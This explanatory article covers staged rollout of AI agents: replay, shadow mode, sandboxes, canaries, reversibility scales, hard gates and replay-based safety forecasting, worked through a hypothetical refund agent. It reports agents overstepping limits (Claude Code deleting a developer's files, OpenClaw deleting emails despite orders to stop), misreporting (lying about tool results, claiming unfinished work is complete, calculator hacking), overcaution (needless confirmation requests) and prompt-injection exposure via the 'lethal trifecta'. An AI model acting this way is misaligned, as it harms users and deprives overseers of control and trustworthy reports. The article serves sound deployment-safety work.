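# Limited-mode launches and staged rollout of AI agents

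## What it means to launch an AI agent in a limited mode

In a limited-mode launch, an AI agent works on real inputs while its operator either prevents the agent's errors from taking effect or keeps them small and reversible. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it search a database, run code, send an email or pay out money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents similarly, as AI systems with tools that allow them to take actions. Some tools only read information, while others have side effects, which are changes to something outside the agent's working memory, such as a bank balance, a customer's inbox or a stored record.

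Operators usually proceed in stages. They run the agent on recorded cases, then on live ones without carrying out its actions, then let it act inside a copy of the real system, and finally give it real powers a few at a time. Before each new stage, the agent must pass a gate, which is a condition the operator sets in advance. Meanwhile, the incumbent (the staff or older software already doing the work) keeps doing it.

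### Why an agent's error is harder to contain than a chatbot's

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, nothing happens until somebody reads the answer and acts on it. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats acting directly, rather than informing or recommending, as one of the properties that distinguish more agentic AI systems from less agentic ones. At the workshop behind the report, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch, and the reservation was in place before anyone had checked it. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, but a mistake of this kind still takes effect in the same way.

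Detection lag is the time between an agent's error and the moment when someone notices it and stops the agent. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds, along with the stored history that would have let him restore them. The damage was complete before he could have read a warning. The account rests on a single Reddit post, since deleted, so the exact figures may be unreliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that because agents act autonomously, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

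Tests designed for chatbots miss harm that an agent does through its actions. An agent can reply politely while copying private data out through a tool call, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such an agent passes a test for harmful text but fails a test for harmful action. Good test results for the underlying model also may not carry over to the agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same language models run as chatbots.

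Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, typically actions like sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions in the sample, most of them presumably correct. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the company could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually revert an edit. An agent that mainly writes to customers or moves money would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

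The best source on the errors themselves is a catalogue of public cases, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which contains 487 records of agent-related events. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The 24% is not a failure rate, because people disclose the events that seem worth disclosing. For planning a launch, it is more useful to know that 92 of the records describe safety failures with no attacker involved. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 agent security tests, covers only failures that an attacker triggers, and an operator who tests only for attacks will miss ordinary mistakes.

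### Five things a launch can limit

Take an agent that handles refund requests for a shop. Its operator can limit five things:

- Whether its actions take effect. The surrounding software can record "pay this customer $80" and pay nobody.
- Where they take effect. The agent can pay the refund in a copy of the payment system that holds no money.
- Which actions it may take. It might have permission to refund up to $50 and none to close an account.
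- Which customers its errors can reach. The shop can send it one request in a hundred and leave the others with staff.
- Whether a person approves. An employee can confirm each payment before it goes out.

Each stage of a launch combines these settings. Replay means running the new agent on recorded cases. Shadow mode means running it on live inputs and recording the actions it proposes without carrying them out. An isolated copy of the real system, often called a sandbox, lets the agent's actions take effect without reaching anyone outside. Limited authority lets the agent act on the real system within set bounds.

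| Stage | Do actions take effect? | Where? | Which actions? | Whom can errors reach? | Does a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (past cases) | No | Nowhere | Any, as proposals | Nobody | No need |
| Shadow mode (live inputs) | No | Nowhere | Any, as proposals | Nobody | No need; the incumbent acts |
| Isolated copy | Yes | In the copy | Any that the copy supports | Nobody outside | No need |
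| Limited authority | Yes | In the real system | A permitted list, with caps | Often a small share of users | Often, for some or all actions |
| Full release | Yes | In the real system | All that the job requires | Every user | Only where the operator keeps a standing rule |

Replay and shadow mode have the same settings on all five limits, but replay uses old inputs and shadow mode uses live ones.

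Only replay, shadow mode and the isolated copy are meant to prevent errors from having consequences. An operator who grants an agent limited authority should expect some small errors to have consequences, but gains evidence from real conditions. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a classification of test environments, describes this tradeoff for supervised field trials, which yield records of interventions and incidents but involve direct harm and risks to privacy.

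A setup meant to make an agent's errors harmless can still fail to prevent damage. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer who lost his files had told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last one rebuilt a test folder containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case to the live files. The agent's clean-up followed the junctions and deleted what it found there, because no technical restriction enforced the instruction to stay inside the copy.

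Testing an agent only in the harmless stages limits what can be claimed about it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer services running, describes what it calls an evaluation ladder. Replay uses realistic cases but keeps the benefit of hindsight. A sandbox tests the agent's tools and its ability to recover. Shadow mode adds live events, and a narrow release into production adds action that the operator can reverse. The survey's rule is that no claim about an agent may go beyond the highest rung on which someone has evaluated it.

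In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected the assistant OpenClaw to her main email account after it had worked correctly on a test mailbox. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that it then began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails despite her orders to stop. Her trial had shown only that OpenClaw worked on the test mailbox. A cap of, say, ten deletions an hour would have kept the damage from the same failure small.

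The order of these stages is not settled. The survey places the sandbox before shadow mode, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on systems that learn by trial and error, puts simulator tests before shadow mode too. A team can also start with shadow mode, which gives the agent real inputs but keeps its actions from taking effect, and then move to a sandbox, where its actions take effect only in an isolated copy of the real environment.

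Human approval is the limit most likely to weaken as people use an agent. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. Relying on interruptions instead of approving each action is reasonable for code but a poor choice for payments, because interrupting the agent after a transfer is too late to stop it.

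### Where the techniques came from

Most of this practice is older than AI agents. In 2008 Facebook was about to add chat for some 70 million users and needed to know whether its servers could handle the load. A post by one of its engineers (Facebook, 2008) describes a "dark launch" period in which ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, queried them for which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without showing users any of this. According to Adweek's *Facebook Chat*, the company then opened the service in stages, first to employees, then to school networks, then to geographical networks and finally to everyone.

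A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users or requests before the rest. *Canary Release* (2014) traces the term to the caged birds that miners took underground because toxic gas would kill the birds first. An operator can pick the early users at random, by region, or from its own staff. Google's *Canarying Releases* also includes evaluation in the definition, with engineers comparing the part of the service that received the change with the remainder, which serves as a control.

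If a new version of a website has problems, engineers route its users back to the old one, which repairs most of the damage. Routing customers away from a faulty refund agent prevents further mistakes but doesn't recover the money already paid. An agent's operator therefore needs to limit the amounts the agent can pay and the types of action it can take, as well as keep its share of users small.

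Machine-learning engineers took over the dark launch and changed its purpose. Facebook had tested whether its servers could carry the load; they wanted to know whether a model made good decisions. In *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), the new model receives live traffic, the old model still answers, and engineers store the new model's predictions for comparison. The guide separates deploying a model, which means running it on production machines, from releasing it, which means letting it affect customers. The blogger nlathia, in *Shadow mode deployments*, gives an example close to customer service. A team had built text classifiers to trigger automatic answers, ran them on live conversations without sending the answers, and had people check a sample of the decisions. Within days the team knew how accurate the classifiers were on current data. (Tesla has used the term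 "shadow mode" for driving software that runs without steering the car.)

A classifier's decision is easy to withhold because the software can simply log it. An agent causes side effects while it works, so the operator has to intercept individual tool calls. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore defines shadow mode for agents as a run on real inputs that blocks external writes and irreversible actions.

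Staged release began separately, among developers of AI models. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest to the largest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own account, the intervals left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. People disputed the value of this approach then and still do. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but someone leaked the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) within 12 days.

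OpenAI's stages controlled how capable a model outsiders could obtain, whereas a company that launches an agent controls what its own system may do. The company can withdraw a permission within hours, but as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.

### A refund agent in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's staff handle 2,000 refund requests a day. The retailer wants an agent that reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the claim fits the rules, pays the refund, updates the order record and emails the customer. The agent saves $3 on each request it handles, and a reviewer needs 5 minutes to check one of its cases.

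Some of the agent's mistakes will be severe errors, meaning that nobody can undo them or that they cost more than a stated limit. The agent might, for instance, pay a large refund to a fraudster who then empties the account. Staff make severe errors too, so the example counts only those beyond what staff would have made on the same requests. Each of these costs the retailer $2,000.

At full volume the agent saves $6,000 a day. Three additional severe errors a day would cancel that saving, so it breaks even at 3 such errors in 2,000 requests, or about one in 667. Even if the agent handled 99.8% of requests without such an error, it would lose the retailer $2,000 a day.

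Having a person approve every case is not a permanent solution. At five minutes each, checking 2,000 cases takes 10,000 minutes, or a full day's work for about 21 people. At $36 an hour for labour, each check costs $3, which is exactly what the agent saves per case.

The retailer can instead limit its exposure, the number of real cases in which an agent's error could take effect. In shadow mode, the exposure is zero, however many requests the agent processes. In a 1% canary release, it is 20 requests a day. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes an additional severe error in one out of a hundred requests, and the retailer takes three days to detect it. At full volume, the faulty agent would handle 6,000 requests in that time, with an expected loss of about $120,000, compared with 60 requests and $1,200 at 1%.

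The small share also makes the agent's failure rate slow to measure. At 20 requests a day, an agent that fails at exactly the break-even rate produces one additional severe error every 33 days on average, so two weeks without one would give the retailer very little evidence that the agent does better than break-even.

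## Deciding what the trial must show before it starts

The retailer will learn little from a trial of the refund agent if nobody has decided beforehand which errors count as severe. Once results arrive, people who want the launch to succeed may find reasons to reclassify errors or leave out cases that count against it. Before the trial, the team therefore lists what the agent can do, defines minor and severe errors, measures the staff's own error rate, and writes down which results would let the agent advance and which would stop it.

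The choice of measure also greatly changes the result. OpenRCA 2.0 tests how well agents find the causes of failures in computer services. According to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, accuracy is 76.0% when an agent only has to name the right service and 20.7% when it has to find the complete set of causes. A team that chooses its measure after seeing both numbers can make the same agent look good or bad.

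### Listing every action

The list covers everything the agent's tools and logins permit, whether or not the job needs it. If the refund agent's login lets it change a customer's payout details, that action belongs on the list until someone removes the permission. For each action, the team notes whether it only reads or also writes, whether the retailer can undo it, and whom it affects. These properties depend on the tools, so the team can settle them before the agent runs. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by whether another action can reverse them, makes the same point.

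Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. A tool's publisher can attach hints that the tool only reads data, makes destructive changes, is safe to call again with the same inputs, or deals with the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that nothing enforces these hints. A tool marked as read-only can therefore still delete files.

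Many publishers supply no useful hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. Publishers had set the "destructive" hint on 65.8% of them, but the hint is meaningful only for tools that can change things, and just 12.9% of all the tools could change things and had the hint. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its random sample had no hints of any kind. A team therefore has to classify its agent's actions by hand.

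Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools into four groups by their consequences: tools that only compute, tools that only read, tools that write something people can correct later, and tools that do something nobody can undo. They put refunds, cancelled orders and sent emails in the last group. An email technically only adds a message to a mailbox, but nobody can undo it once the recipients have read it.

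They also flag actions that are unsafe to repeat. For example, if the connection drops just after an agent pays a refund and the agent tries again, the customer may receive the money twice. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a finer scale of reversibility:

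- R0: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1: the operator can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a known further action repairs the change at a limited, predictable cost.
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside organisation or an unknown amount of work.
- R4: nothing can recall the change or make up for it.

An action counts as R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A refund doesn't qualify because the retailer can't take money back out of a customer's bank account on its own, and an email doesn't qualify because the customer already has it.

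Even an R1 action can be risky to undo. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's file trials where someone edited the file after the agent did, restoring a saved copy erased the later edits. A retailer that restores Monday's order record can likewise lose the note a colleague added on Tuesday. A more cautious rule restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This kept the later work every time but left the agent's edit in place for a person to sort out.

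Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools, putting 62.1% in class R0 and 21.5% in class R4. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The new rating matched the draft in 75 cases and was stricter in 67. A team could have two people separately label its own agent's actions and use the stricter class until they resolve any difference.

Actions that look harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. If an agent can see private data, read text written by strangers and send messages out, a stranger can steal the data by writing instructions into the text. The programmer Simon Willison calls these three abilities together the "lethal trifecta", and the refund agent has all of them. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded attacks on agents and found that asking for approval before every write would have caught 18. The other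 11 depended on fetching web pages, which looks like reading but can expose data to outsiders.

### Deciding which errors are severe

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a small example of sorting errors by reversibility. Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, launched in January 2025 for Pro subscribers in the United States and became part of ChatGPT that July (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected tasks, such as shopping and managing email.

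It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily reverse 8 of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other 5 to be irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

- one email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed labels from many emails at once
- one medication reminder with the wrong date
- one wrong item in a food order

The model is long out of date, so its error rate is a poor guide to current agents. The list is still useful because it mixes errors that are hard to reverse with errors that could do serious harm. A user can correct the date of a medication reminder in seconds, but may miss a dose if nobody notices the mistake. A user can't return a cooked meal, but loses perhaps $20. A team should therefore record reversibility and harm separately, and ask how long each error could go unnoticed.

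The retailer counts an error as severe if it cannot put the consequences right, or if the error would cost more than, say, $200, including staff time. It looks at consequences because no email can be unsent, so a literal reading of the definition would make every misspelt email a severe error. An overpayment of $15 is minor even if the retailer never recovers the money, because it can write off the loss. An email that reveals one customer's address to another is severe, because the retailer cannot make the recipient forget it.

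The retailer's finished table might look like this, with classes from Waghmare and Sufi's scale:

| Action | Effect | Can the retailer undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Minor error | Severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's message | Reads (R0) | Nothing to undo | Nobody directly | Misreads the reason for the return | None by itself, but hidden instructions can cause one later |
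| Look up the order | Reads (R0) | Nothing to undo | Nobody directly | Opens the wrong order, then corrects itself | None by itself |
| Pay the refund | Writes (R3) | Only if the customer or a bank cooperates | The customer and the retailer | Pays $15 too much | Pays $900 to a fraudster |
| Update the order record | Writes (R1, with a saved copy) | Yes, after checking for later edits | Staff | Enters the wrong reason for the return | Erases payment history that has no saved copy |
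| Email the customer | Writes (R4) | No | The customer, or a stranger if the address is wrong | Misspells a name | Reveals another customer's details |
| Pass the request to staff | Writes (R1) | Yes | Staff and the waiting customer | Passes on an easy case | Sends an urgent fraud report to a queue nobody reads |
| Change payout details | Writes (R3) | Not after money has gone out | The customer | None | Any use at all |

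The job does not require the last action, so the retailer should remove the permission before the trial.

### Measuring the staff by the same rubric

The retailer needs to know the staff's rate of severe errors so that it can count only the errors the agent would add. Suppose staff make two severe errors a day in 2,000 requests and the agent would make four. At $2,000 each, the two additional errors cost $4,000 against a saving of $6,000, so the agent gains the retailer $2,000 a day. If the retailer counted all four errors, they would cost $8,000 and the agent would appear to lose it $2,000 a day.

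This comparison works only if the retailer looks as hard for staff errors as for the agent's. In a trial, reviewers may check every decision the agent makes, while many staff errors come to light only when a customer complains. If complaints reveal just one of the staff's two daily errors, the agent seems to add three errors a day and only break even. The fairest method is to have reviewers grade a random sample of staff decisions alongside the agent's, using the same written definitions and without knowing who made each decision.

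Human reviewers miss errors too. An article on pilot contracts published by Mondaq suggests that measuring the share they catch may be as important as measuring the agent's own error rate. The retailer can estimate that share by slipping some known errors into the sample.

### Thresholds and hard gates

A team can trade some criteria against each other. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* give two sample thresholds: at least 85% of an AI feature's explanations should be technically correct, and 95% of responses should arrive within three seconds. A team might reasonably accept a four-second response if accuracy rose to 95%.

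Other criteria are hard gates, meaning that good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure. If the refund agent makes a single unauthorised payment, it does not advance, however accurate or inexpensive to run it is. An average score would hide that payment, because an agent that errs in 10 of 2,000 test cases scores 99.5% whether it misspelt ten names or misspelt nine and sent one refund to a stranger's card. An unauthorised payment also shows that the software meant to block it did not work and will let similar payments through.

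*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sets a separate test objective for each of six kinds of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after updates, and misuse. Zhou writes about assistants built into regulated software, but separate objectives help with agents too, because a team that reports them separately cannot hide a privacy failure behind good factual accuracy.

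A hard gate needs a narrow definition. For the retailer, a payment is unauthorised if it exceeds the agent's limit, goes to an account other than the one that paid for the order, has no matching order, or repeats an earlier refund. Software can check all of these. A refund within the limits but not justified by store policy is an error of judgement. Staff make such errors too, and no agent would pass a gate that allowed none, so the retailer should set a threshold for them instead.

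Training the model to refuse is not enough to meet a hard gate, which permits no exceptions. OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking transactions, and Operator refused 94% of them in a test on artificial examples. The other 6% would fail the gate, so the payment software itself has to enforce the limit.

The retailer's criteria might be:

| Criterion | Type | Level | If the agent misses it |
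|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that reviewers judge correct | Threshold | At least 97% | Weigh the errors against the savings, or fix and retest |
| Requests passed to staff | Threshold | At most 20% | Recalculate the savings |
| Severe financial errors beyond the staff's | Threshold | At most 1 in 1,000 (break-even is 1 in 667) | Stay at the current stage unless the savings per request rise |
| Unauthorised payments | Hard gate | None | Stop, find the cause and restart the count |
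| Customer data sent to the wrong person | Hard gate | None | Stop, find the cause and restart the count |

The more cases a trial covers without an unauthorised payment, the stronger the evidence that the true rate is low, but such a result does not prove that the rate is zero.

### Stopping rules and exclusions

When an outside supplier provides the agent, a contract can set many of these rules. Mondaq recommends that it distinguish problems the supplier may fix and retest from events that pause or end the pilot. The contract should also specify who evaluates the agent, over what period, on which data and against which human or system baseline. The pilot should not lead automatically to deployment. Mondaq also cautions that contract terms mostly determine who bears the cost of a failure and do not prevent it.

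The retailer's stopping rules should name the person who can halt the agent and set an end date for the trial. Without an end date, a team can keep extending an inconclusive trial until a lucky stretch makes the agent look ready. The team should also test the off switch before relying on it, and measure how long the agent takes to stop.

Some cases should be excluded, such as requests that arrived while the payment system was down. The rule for excluding them should depend only on facts that the agent's answer cannot influence, like the start and end of the outage. Otherwise a reviewer can call a case "unusual" and exclude it after seeing that the agent got it wrong. The final results should state how many cases were excluded and why.

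The trial also needs a rule for counting cases that the agent passes to staff. An agent can appear more accurate by attempting only easy cases, so *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* calls for results on both the cases attempted and all eligible cases. If the refund agent passes on 30% of requests and decides 98% of the others correctly, it has correctly resolved 68.6% of all requests, and the retailer's savings depend on that lower figure.

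The plan also has to cover changes to the agent during the trial, since a new model or payment tool can make earlier results irrelevant. The survey treats every promotion as reversible. It recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or its monitoring data change, and keeping it there until new evidence justifies its former powers. For the retailer, the simplest rule is to list in advance which changes restart the count.

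### Matching each question to a stage

GitHub, the software-hosting company, has published a sequence of stages for workflows in which an AI agent acts on a code project. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* starts with reports and ends with direct changes to the live project. Applied to the refund agent, its four steps answer different questions:

- Report-only: the agent describes what it found. Does it understand the customers' requests?
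- Staged: the agent proposes changes, and the software shows a preview of each. Would it pay the right refunds?
- Shadow evaluation: the agent makes real changes to a target outside production. Does the payment tool work, and does a repeated call pay twice?
- Direct writes: the agent changes the live system. What happens to real customers and real money?

GitHub's "shadow evaluation" is an isolated copy. Shadow mode is closer to the "staged" step, in which the software skips every write (GitHub, *Staged Mode*).

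GitHub considers previews sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision. A team needs the isolated copy when the write itself could go wrong, for example because two processes change the same record at once or the agent has the wrong permissions. The retailer should not use previews to rule out double payments, because no payment takes place in a preview.

GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it, rather than reconstruct it from logs later. They should also record who or what made any later correction, because some corrections aren't reliable evidence that the agent made a mistake. For example, a nightly script might change an order record without anyone having judged the agent's decision to be wrong.

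The team should then decide how strong a claim it wants the trial to support. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* grades evidence from E0 to E4:

| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | The design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including tests with deliberately introduced faults | How accurate systems are relative to each other on those tests |
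| E2 | A replay of real past cases | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, shadow mode or a deployed component | People use the system |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether outcomes improved and what harm occurred |

The survey's audit of 22 language-model systems for running computer services found little evidence for those allowed to do the most. Fourteen systems only gave advice, and six could investigate but change nothing. Only two could make changes: Nissist, which its developers tested with 20 engineers and five incidents (E3), and STRATUS, which was tested on interactive benchmarks (E1). Neither had a controlled comparison in production. No system in the audit had been tested in the intermediate role, where a person approves each action.

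In the wider literature the survey reviewed, the only E4 result came from Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures and takes a small set of preventive actions. Its developers measured outcomes in production over fifteen months. According to the survey, such results are scarce because measuring an agent's errors in production exposes the service to those errors. The audit covers published research in one field, so companies may have better evidence that they have not released.

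For the refund agent, replay would supply E2 evidence and shadow mode would supply E3. To claim that the agent saves money after losses, the retailer needs E4 evidence, which requires randomly assigning some live requests to the agent and others to staff, then comparing the costs. The retailer has to plan this before release, because no comparison group remains once every request goes to the agent.

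## Replaying past cases with a new agent

The retailer can first test its agent by replaying requests that staff have already handled. At 2,000 requests a day, one month supplies 60,000 cases. An agent that made additional severe errors at exactly the break-even rate would make about 90 of them on those cases. A 1% canary release would take more than eight years to produce as many.

The agent must see only what staff could see at the time. Suppose a customer claimed in March that a parcel never arrived. The order record now shows that staff paid the refund, and it may also show that the courier found the parcel in April. An agent that reads the current record can copy the staff's decision or use the courier's later finding, which will make it look better than it is. The retailer therefore needs each record as it stood when the request came in.

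Grading is expensive too. Having people review all 60,000 answers at $3 each would cost $180,000, so software has to grade most of them while people check a sample.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a replay method called Deployment Simulation and reported how often its forecasts were wrong. OpenAI tested the method mainly on ChatGPT conversations, then extended it to coding agents.

### The five steps

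Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. They proceed as follows:

1. Sample past conversations. They draw recent conversations with the current model at random and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Regenerate the next response. The new model answers that message, in conditions as close to real use as they can manage.
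3. Audit for new faults. Software searches the answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the forecasts. For each kind of misbehavior they fix the grading instructions, count how often it occurs in the new answers, and record that rate as the forecast.
5. Check after release. They apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Sampling past cases at random allows the result to be used as a forecast. Safety tests often use prompts chosen for their difficulty, and the failure rate on those prompts does not predict the rate in ordinary use. If the retailer tested its agent on the fifty worst fraud attempts of the past year, it would learn whether the agent can handle fraud, but not how many bad payments to expect in a week.

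The last step tests the replay itself. Without it, a team has no way of knowing whether its replays have predicted anything.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

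The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file. Its forecasts apply to the remaining traffic. A retailer that excluded requests with photos because they are awkward to process would learn little about claims for damaged goods.

They compared the method with two simpler ones. One used "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

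Deployment Simulation predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than the hard prompts did. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on them, so they showed no change. The lead shrinks when small changes are included, to 20 of 27 rates (74%) against 16 (59%).

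The forecast rates themselves were less reliable. Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The retailer's threshold for the refund agent is 1 additional severe error in 1,000 requests, and its break-even point is 1 in 667, which is 1.5 times as high. Even a typical forecast error could therefore mean that an agent that just met the threshold in replay saves the retailer nothing in live use. A replay result of 1 in 5,000 would leave a much safer margin.

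Assuming no change turned out to be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues had chosen a score in advance that penalises a forecast for making the observed count improbable. If *K* of *N* responses have a fault and the forecast rate is *p*, the penalty per response is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*. For GPT-5.4, the replays scored better than "no change" on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but their average score was slightly worse. A few large misses cancelled the gains, as these examples show (all rates are per 100,000 responses):

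| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | No change |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

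The replay forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 rates that moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 steadier rates. Williams and colleagues argue that the large changes matter most for a decision to release. That is reasonable, but a team doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so it can't rely only on the forecasts for those rates.

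The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. It implied a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate tripled. If the retailer forecast one severe error in 10,000 requests and that was too low by the same factor, the true rate would be one in 476 and the agent would lose money.

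The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not made strictly before release. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved its software after the model came out, and registered a new set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

The audit for new faults has had one real success, and only in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit finds it in a replay with that model, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. The fault was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that an audit would catch a rarer one.

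### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay software behaves differently from the real system, or because people send the new model different requests than they sent the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an additional replay.

The researchers had made their forecast by running GPT-5.4 on old GPT-5.2 conversations. After the release, they also ran it on conversations from real use of GPT-5.4. A perfect replay of these newer conversations would reproduce the rates seen in real use, so any difference from those rates comes from the replay environment. The difference between the two replays measures the effect of changed inputs, because both use the same model and software.

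The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was using different software to generate the replayed answers than to serve ChatGPT's users, and it has since corrected this. That is encouraging because a team can repair its own software, even though it can't control what its customers ask.

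The choice of past conversations still matters. The rate of a given fault often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that the newest conversations may make the best sample. For a shop, last month's requests are probably a better guide than last year's, except just before a season such as Christmas, when requests will differ from last month's.

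An operator without suitable records of its own might use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested how well this works by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were rough but useful for ordinary chat failures. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Public chats are therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for a retailer's own refund cases.

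On a first launch, the retailer has no earlier agent to replay, so it cannot yet measure how closely its replay environment matches real conditions. Once the new agent has run in shadow mode, the retailer can replay the same requests and check whether the agent makes the same proposals at the same rates.

For later versions, a developer can replay the old and new agents on the same cases and compare the results. A flaw in the environment that affects both equally then mostly cancels out. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI forecasts that Sol will misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in a replay.

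### Standing in for the tools

A chat model needs only the earlier text to write its next reply. An agent also needs results from its tools, and those results depend on systems that have changed since the original case. The refund agent might look up an order's delivery status, then the customer's earlier claims, then the balance on a gift card. The record contains only the results of lookups that staff made, so if the agent looks up anything else, there is no stored result to return.

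Connecting the agent to the live systems would return results for its tool calls, but its mistakes would also take effect. Rebuilding the old state of every system is often impractical, since a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task.

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024) offered a way around this by having a second language model write the responses that the tools might have returned. Williams and colleagues used this idea and gave the second model four aids. The right-hand column shows possible equivalents for the retailer.

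| Aid | In OpenAI's coding test | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | The tool calls the old model made, with their results | The lookups staff made and what they saw |
| A snapshot | The code as it stood at the time, in a container where commands can run | The order records as they stood when the request arrived |
| Past responses | A searchable database of tool calls and answers from other conversations | Typical replies from the payment system, including refusals and timeouts |
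| Read-only access | Network services that the second model can read but not change | The courier's tracking page |

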